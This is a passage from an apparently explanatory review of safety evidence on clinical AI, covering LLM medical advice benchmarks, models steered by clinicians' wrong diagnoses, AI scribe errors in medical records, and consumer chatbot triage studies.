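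One study focused on 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who removed every bad recommendation but added nothing would have prevented fewer than one in five of them.

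These rates partly reflect how strictly the benchmark defines an error. The scoring software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. The benchmark also measures potential harm in written cases, mostly about outpatients with puzzling but non-urgent problems.

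Wu and colleagues then tested how doctors used such advice. They recruited 101 US generalist doctors, who each wrote management plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's LLM GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in ability affect the comparison less, though what a doctor learns in one condition could carry over into the next.

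Doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored lower than the leading LLMs working alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. They often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested, and included some that it had missed. Plans that combined the doctors' own actions with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions to them.

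This shows that a doctor and an LLM can cover each other's gaps. But the rubric gives credit for completeness, and the doctors may have left some things out on purpose. A doctor with ten minutes may reasonably skip low-priority tests. The study did not follow any patients, so it can't show which of the missing actions would have mattered.

The researchers also had LLMs review one another's answers. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. The final reviewer had to be a strong model. A doctor's review of AI advice also needs to be independent, so that the doctor and the AI are less likely to make the same errors.

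### Steering the model towards one's own error

Doctors who ask an LLM for a second opinion often tell it their own opinion first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's answers, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mostly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first worked from the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

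When the models saw an expert's list of diagnoses, they gave at least three of the same ones in 93.5% of runs, compared with 65.8% when they hadn't seen it. They also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so part of this gain could come from copying.

The researchers also wrote lists that left out the correct diagnosis, as an inexperienced clinician might. Given these lists, the models were less likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 points on average. The older GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it.

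The misleading lists also included harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

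When an LLM repeats a doctor's diagnosis, its answer can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a doctor has misdiagnosed 100 patients, and an LLM given only their symptoms and test results would include the right diagnosis for 80 of them. If that share falls by 30 percentage points when the LLM is also given the doctor's diagnosis, roughly the drop for GPT-4o, it includes the right diagnosis for only 50. For the other 50, the doctor gets no warning, and some of the answers may appear to support the mistake.

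The clinicians in these experiments were simulated and the cases were unusually difficult, so the rates may not carry over to a clinic. But the results suggest that, as a precaution, the doctor and the model should each form an opinion before seeing the other's. That is hard to arrange when the software reads the doctor's notes automatically, because the notes usually contain the diagnosis.

### Losing skill through reliance

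A clinician who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known clinical example is an observational study of colonoscopy. After their clinics began using AI, doctors found precancerous growths less often in procedures done without it than they had before. This is a warning sign, but comparing two periods can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe the long-term effects of deskilling as poorly quantified.

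Even a modest loss of skill would matter to a threat model. Suppose the software finds 80% of growths, a doctor working alone also finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 4%. If the doctor's own rate falls to 70%, together they miss 6%, which is 50% more, even though the software hasn't changed. The hospital also has a weaker fallback when the system is down. Results for procedures with AI might still look acceptable, but the hospital could detect the decline by having doctors do some procedures without it.

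### What happened in Kenya's clinics

Most of these experiments end when the clinician makes a decision on paper. The two Kenyan studies mentioned earlier followed AI advice into real care at Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of the care there. They have a three-year diploma and a licence to diagnose and prescribe, but are not doctors.

In the first version of the tool, the clinician could press a button to send the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o for comments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covered 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Kenyan doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed type of advice.

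Almost all of the advice (99%) agreed with local guidelines, and only 50 responses (3.4%) contained hallucinations. In one, the LLM took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Even so, 115 visits included potentially harmful advice. The reviewers rated this advice as a major concern in 37 of those visits. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug.

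| Outcome | Visits |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice fully reflected in the final notes | 25 |
| Harmful advice partly reflected in the final notes | 42 |
| Harmful advice not acted on | 48 |
| Existing risk fully removed after the advice | 67 |
| Existing risk partly removed after the advice | 51 |
| Existing risk left in place despite helpful advice | 362 |

According to the paper's abstract, the tool fully mitigated an existing risk in 118 visits, but in the detailed results, 67 of these were full successes and 51 were partial.

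Clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), at least in part, but the advice reduced an existing risk in only 118 of the 480 visits (25%) in which it could have helped. A later audit of the major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In those visits, the clinician could "adopt" the harmful advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan, so the difference in rates doesn't show that clinicians prefer bad advice. The tool used GPT-4o, the model most influenced by clinicians' mistakes in Lopez and colleagues' experiments.

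The safety study had no comparison group, and its reviewers worked from notes. The reviewers often had to make fine judgements, and one of them raised ten of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient.

Penda then changed the tool to check notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits at Penda. According to Normand and colleagues, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

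*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used an almost identical tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering an adverse event.

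Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference may have reversed after adjustment because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

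The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other group, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But if bad advice seriously injured one patient in 5,000, we would expect only about one such injury in the trial. At the rate of visits in the safety study, there would be about 16 such injuries across the network every three months.

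Some benefit may also have been lost in the trial because clinicians did not act on sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts judged their decision to follow or not follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Since most of the advice was sound, many of these unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on it.

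Clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged from their notes. But they could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

### When human review counts as a control

Having a clinician in the process is not enough to make it safe. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work that sets four conditions for oversight, which amount to knowledge, time, authority and a real chance to intervene.

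The reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise the error. To catch the one about the ramipril tablets, they need to know how doctors in the UK make up an unusual dose. In the case of the woman of 80, they need to know why she stopped her heart drugs, and the reason may not be in the record they see. Adding another reviewer won't help if nobody in the process has that information.

A reviewer's workload can show whether they have enough time to check AI advice. If a pharmacist has an hour to approve 60 AI medication reviews, each one gets a minute. That may be long enough to spot a tenfold overdose, but not to phone a specialist about methotrexate. The reviewer also needs enough attention, which a nurse who has already dealt with a dozen false alerts may not have.

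A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. On the invented sepsis ward, the rules require the nurse to call the doctor after every alert, so a nurse who thinks an alert is false can't stop it from taking up the doctor's time. Formal authority can still be weak in practice, for example if a junior doctor has to justify every override to a manager but never has to justify accepting the advice.

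Finally, the review must happen while it can still change the outcome. A doctor who checks AI prescriptions at the end of the day cannot prevent harm from a first dose taken at noon. If software marks a referral as routine and nobody looks at routine referrals for three months, even a careful review by the specialist may come too late to help the patient.

All four conditions have to hold for the same patient. If each holds 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all four hold only about 66% of the time. Even when all four hold, the clinician may follow wrong advice, as the radiologists did.

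A hospital can test how well clinicians review AI advice by adding known errors, including omissions, to simulated cases and counting how many of the errors they catch under normal time pressure. It can record the catch rate in the hazard log, with separate figures for night shifts and less experienced staff. Until it has measured that rate, the hospital can estimate the risk twice, once with the catch rate it hopes for and once with no review. If the risk is acceptable only in the first case, the system's safety depends on an untested review.

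## What can go wrong when AI writes the medical record?

An error in an AI-drafted note can affect later care. The next doctor may use the note to choose a drug, and a specialist may use it to decide how soon to see the patient, though neither heard the consultation. Checking a draft note can seem less urgent to the clinician than checking AI advice, because the note seems only to record decisions already made. About 40% of UK GPs have said they used ambient scribes, according to the University of Edinburgh, so these errors could reach many records.

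### How one error spreads

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, a clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, an early treatment for a heart attack.

The study ended with the note. The table continues the story with invented details, and assumes the patient had said they had no allergies.

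| Stage | What happens | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The patient says "none" while coughing | The GP and the patient, who both know the answer |
| Transcript | The software can't make out the answer | The GP, if the software marks the gap |
| Draft note | The scribe writes "allergic to aspirin" | The GP, by comparing the draft with what the patient said |
| Sign-off | The GP signs the note after seeing six more patients | The GP, who may no longer remember the answer |
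| Referral letter | The software copies the allergy into a letter to a cardiologist | The patient, if they get a copy and read it |
| Problem list | A member of staff adds the allergy to the coded list of problems and allergies | A pharmacist who knows the patient has taken aspirin before |
| Next prescription | The patient has a heart attack, and the hospital's software warns the doctor not to give aspirin | The patient or a relative, if the doctor asks them |

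The GP is the only clinician who can compare the note with the conversation, because everyone else has only other records to check it against. By the time of the heart attack, the note, the letter and the allergy list all contain the same copied mistake, though they look like three separate sources. The allergy warning, normally a safeguard, now makes harm more likely. Correcting the original note would not correct the copies, and copying is routine in medicine. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text duplicated earlier notes.

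Errors have also reached real records. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool's false diagnoses ended up in a patient's NHS record after the practice apparently failed to correct them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the charity CARE on AI transcription in social care, mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. A social worker who read such a warning would have good reason to act on it.

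### Kinds of error

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected several NHS cases. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that underlies conditions such as multiple sclerosis. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, an AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination.

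The table combines Healthwatch's cases with examples from Fox and colleagues.

| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note describes a physical examination, but the consultation was by telephone | Knowing that it was a telephone call |
| Omission | A summary leaves out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for a migraine drug | Remembering the instruction |
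| Lost negation | "Null demyelination" becomes demyelination | The original test report |
| Confused drug names | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine | The prescription |
| Wrong person | A grandmother's cancer appears as the mother's | Asking the patient again |
| Plan recorded as done | An ECG that the patient still has to arrange appears as already done | The lack of an ECG result |
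| Wrong patient (invented) | The scribe keeps recording after one patient leaves and adds the next patient's symptoms to the first one's note | Comparing the note with the reason for the appointment |

At least one of the Healthwatch errors reported by The Next Web was an invented statement, although The Next Web describes the errors as real sentences that came out slightly wrong. One scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. As a safeguard, a list of similar-sounding drug names might catch a mix-up between Cetraben and cetirizine, but not the invented Prozac instruction. The comparison with the patient's medication list in hazard log entry H-014 might catch both, though it wouldn't detect a missing diagnosis.

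Some errors repeat things the clinician did say. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two of the three AI scribes recorded that a thumb splint had been applied. Software that only checked whether the transcript mentioned a thumb splint would miss this error.

In consultations with more than two people, a scribe can also attribute one person's symptoms to another, such as a father's chest pain to his son. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six products used in Canadian primary care, found that multiple speakers and side conversations affected the quality of the notes.

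Fox and colleagues found that scribes often filled gaps with invented identities. One scribe described a man called John Smith as a 32-year-old woman and, in a different consultation, named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. They could not test whether a note ends up in the wrong patient's record, because they gave the scribes no records.

### How often do scribes make errors?

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-by-sentence check of LLM-written notes. The researchers worked at the company Tortus AI when they posted an earlier version in 2024. In 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, an LLM wrote 450 notes from 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

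Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained clinically relevant information that the notes omitted. Even low rates per sentence add up, because the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110. The table converts the results to errors per 100 notes. A major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

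| Per 100 notes | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 42 | 19 |
| Omitted sentences | 380 | 64 |

Almost a third of the hallucinations were negations, the same broad type of error as the missing "null".

Results also varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. After one set of prompt changes, major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10. But when the researchers had the LLM extract the facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. With only 25 notes per experiment, small differences could be due to chance, but a difference this large is hard to explain that way. A vendor could make a similar, seemingly sensible change in an update without the clinic knowing.

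Fox and colleagues tested products already on sale, mostly in August 2026. They had Claude Opus 5 look for possible errors in 565 notes and rate the importance of each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute the 5,898 possible errors rated high or medium, and a third LLM settled disagreements. In 177 notes (31.3%), at least one error was not refuted. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

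Two clinicians separately checked samples of the errors that the LLMs had not rejected and confirmed 32 of 33. They also thought all 13 rejected errors they saw were real. This suggests that the LLMs rejected too many, though the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them. The researchers have a commercial interest because they build tools for evaluating AI.

The study's most useful experiment measured how much the result depended on the reviewers' instructions. In a sample of 115 notes, the full set of LLM reviewers found errors in 27.8% when told to reject any finding they reasonably could. One of those LLMs found errors in 96.5% of the same notes when told to look for anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A hospital that asks a vendor for an error rate therefore also needs to ask what counted as an error and who checked the notes.

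The same caution applies to the wide range of published hallucination rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches Asgari and colleagues' figure, which is the percentage of sentences that contain a hallucination. The percentage of notes that contain one will usually be higher, because a single hallucinated sentence is enough for a note to be counted.

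Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved. Trust the Evidence's *The AI Scribe Illusion* reports that, in at least one test, nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, such as the wrong medication, and 17 left out important mental health details. The tests used two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Two consultations are too few to estimate any product's error rate, but all 20 scribes produced at least one significant inaccuracy.

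### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions made up 77% of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' study. In Fox and colleagues' study, they made up only 23% of all errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the three other studies Fox and colleagues use for comparison. Their figure was lower largely because their reviewers confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Reviewers can check a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript for the claim, but to confirm an omission they have to judge whether the missing information belonged in the note.

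A clinician who reads a draft faces the same difficulty, and usually doesn't look at the transcript. If the note leaves out the repeat prescription for migraine, the clinician can check every line and never think of the prescription. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, also concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Automated checking is also weak at detecting missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion study summarised by Fox and colleagues, tested whether LLMs could tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LLMs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content.

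The LLMs did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. At these rates, if 180 of 1,000 notes contained an omission, the software would flag about 66 of them, miss the other 114, and wrongly flag about 51 clean notes. The thresholds did not carry over to notes from the commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the software on its own notes.

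This method also missed a fact's omission from one section of the note when the fact appeared in another. For example, a note might mention a penicillin allergy in the patient's history but leave it out of the allergy section, where the next prescriber will look.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

NHS England requires people who use AI scribes to check the notes and letters before adding them to the record. This check is also why British regulators don't treat a scribe that only summarises as a medical device. But Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians would catch before signing, and they call such a study the obvious next step.

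*For the record*, an older study of speech recognition software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may catch fewer errors in notes written by an LLM, because an LLM's mistakes tend to read smoothly, while the older software mostly converted speech into text and a misheard word often looks odd on the page.

Fox and colleagues describe a more recent vendor study with less encouraging results. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed the errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But it may have flagged things that the clinicians considered harmless. In another study, ten clinicians showed only fair agreement on whether flagged errors were genuine.

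Patients sometimes catch errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient who found a misdiagnosis in a summary and was told it was "a typo". The patient was a healthcare professional, and most people would be less likely to recognise such a mistake. The 44 stories Healthwatch received came from people who chose to respond, so the stories show what can happen but not how often. In a separate Healthwatch poll, almost 90% of people with a recent appointment said they weren't aware of a scribe being used, though in some cases there may not have been one.

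AI can also draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to edit and send. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft for 58% of these, and only about a quarter of all the messages used more than 10% of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

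Clinicians evidently read most drafts before sending them, but the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors they catch. In one Dutch example, the draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician added some sympathy and changed the wait to four weeks. A count of changed words doesn't distinguish between these edits, although only the second affects the patient's care. A hospital could measure how many errors clinicians catch directly by planting known errors in the drafts, as it could with AI advice.

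Draft replies create another kind of wrong-person error, because someone other than the patient may be using the patient's account. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test with messages sent from teenagers' accounts, some of them written by parents or other adults. GPT-4 correctly identified the adult in 76% of those messages. Fewer than 1% of its replies disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for, but even one such reply could tell a parent that their teenager had asked for contraception.

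### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write notes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions in the average clinician-written note. Their LLM averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, which looks slightly better, but the studies may have counted errors differently.

Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have produced conflicting results. Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that blinded raters scored the human notes higher for all five visits. The gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes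 in primary care* (2026). Some recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks. The human note-takers also had no patient to look after, so they may have written better notes than they would in a busy clinic.

A small outpatient study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of AI scribe and clinician notes from the same appointments. The scribe's notes scored slightly higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40). They were a little less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but more thorough (4.56 against 3.94). So even if most of a scribe's errors are omissions, it may still leave out less than a clinician would. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI and human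 scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children.

Overall quality scores don't show which notes are safer, because a well-organised note can still contain a dangerous error. The scores can also depend heavily on the rater. In one emergency department study cited by Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. *One note in three* had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so its 31.3% figure cannot show that AI scribes are worse than clinicians.

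Doctors want AI scribes because documentation takes a lot of their time and contributes to burnout. A randomised trial that Fox and colleagues mention measured doctors' experience of two products, and the groups that used them had 48,349 visits. The trial relied on surveys to find errors, so it could miss any that the doctors had not noticed. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians were enthusiastic, while others found that editing the notes cancelled out the time saved.

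NHS England says scribes could save up to two or three minutes per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The figures come from different settings, and the NHS estimate may already allow for editing. For a GP with 25 patients a day, saving 2.5 minutes on each would free about an hour. If the practice fills that hour with more appointments, the GP will have more notes to sign and no extra time to check them.

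## What can go wrong when patients use the system on their own?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home usually has nothing to check the answer against, whereas a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note heard the consultation and can correct the draft.

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot about a sore calf two days after a long flight. He has a blood clot, and part of it has travelled to his lungs. He is a little breathless, but he blames that on being unfit and doesn't mention it. The chatbot suggests a pulled muscle and recommends rest.

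At a clinic, a nurse might have noticed his breathing and measured his oxygen. She would probably have asked about his chest even though he came about his leg, because she knows that a clot in the leg can travel to the lungs. If she had still suspected a muscle problem, a doctor might have disagreed. And if he had ended up in hospital the next day, the clinic would probably have heard about it.

A good chatbot would make up for some of this, for example by asking whether he is breathless. But it can't examine him, nobody gives a second opinion, and the developer won't learn that he collapsed unless someone reports it.

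### What the model knows and what people get out of it

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much information is lost between an LLM and its user. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday illnesses and asked them to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

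| | LLM given the whole scenario | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without an LLM chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the LLM users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the others did.

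In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the model answered, and at least 34 more between the answer and the participant's decision. Some of the first loss may not matter, because a person who only asks whether to see a doctor may never get a list of conditions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the LLM could usefully reply. A doctor would normally take a history before answering a question like that.

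Participants also struggled to judge the replies. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The replies could also be inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

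A developer who relied on either medical exam questions or simulated patients to test for these problems would underestimate the risk. The LLMs sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where people using them scored below 20%. When an LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

The three LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill, whereas a real patient can feel the pain and answer questions about it, but may be frightened or confused. Better communication would have solved only part of the problem, because the LLMs chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time even when given the whole scenario.

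### False reassurance and needless alarm

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, advises people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it needs.

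The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Each of these 60 vignettes was run in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance. In half the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single correct level of care.

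| Correct level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. These responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these in the main result would have lowered the under-triage rate to about one in six, so the 52% does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues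 suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but has trouble when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

Normal test results sometimes seemed to make the advice worse. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with blood results. In one, ChatGPT Health described the patient's potassium and kidney function as reassuring, although ketoacidosis is an emergency even when those are normal. Across both illnesses, under-triage was slightly more common with the extra findings than without them (56.2% against 46.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

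ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could safely stay at home in 95.3% of responses when it had only their symptoms, but in 34.4% when it also had findings such as test results. It told a man with a mild sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, but never when he had a negative strep test. Most people at home have no such results. ChatGPT Health never told the patients with minor illness to go to the emergency department, so the main harm would be worry and unnecessary appointments. Those appointments could delay care for sicker people, as in the melanoma queue.

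Comments from friends and relatives also affected the advice. In the vignettes where two neighbouring levels of care were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without such a comment and 32 of 240 with one. The reported odds ratio is 11.7, from a model that allows for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give about 4.5. The comments could be falsely reassuring or falsely alarming. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, so the result does not show that comments usually make the advice dangerous.

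The test found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

### Did the test format cause the errors?

The researchers made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much these constraints mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not retest ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

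| Format | Under-triage on the same four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, answer in free text | 50% |

In every free-text case that counted as under-triage, the model had recommended same-day care. The LLMs that scored the answers put this in the "24–48 hours" category because no other category fitted better, which makes free text look much more dangerous. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, getting care that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them.

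A model can also look safer when it answers in free text. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the researchers had produced themselves, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered option, but in every run when they could answer freely.

The original answer key is also open to doubt. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the responses disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. Most of the 52% depends on who is right, because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

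The retest shows that the 52% figure depends heavily on the format and the choice of cases, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. In the original test, ChatGPT Health chose "24–48 hours" in most of the asthma responses, and a patient who followed that advice could wait two days. It would be more useful to test the model in a conversation where it can ask questions and get scripted answers, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues call the most important missing experiment.

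### Advice that leaves the checking to the patient

In the same study, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, such as the patient's temperature or blood sugar. This is reasonable in a conversation, and nurses on telephone lines do the same, but they stay on the line until the patient has checked.

A patient who reads "see a doctor today, or go to hospital if you get worse" has to decide what counts as worse. Someone with asthma may get used to struggling for breath over several hours and not realise they have got worse. Someone else may remember only the first half of the advice, find at nine in the evening that the surgery is closed, and go to bed. In both cases, the failure occurs after the system has given sound advice.

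Self-treatment can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what helps with a sore knee. It suggests ibuprofen, which is a sensible choice for most people but raises her risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist who knew her might have asked about her other medicines. If she buys the tablets in a supermarket, nobody asks, and her medical record won't show that she took them. If she later goes to hospital with a bleed, the doctor may never learn that a chatbot suggested the ibuprofen.

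### Missed crises and long conversations

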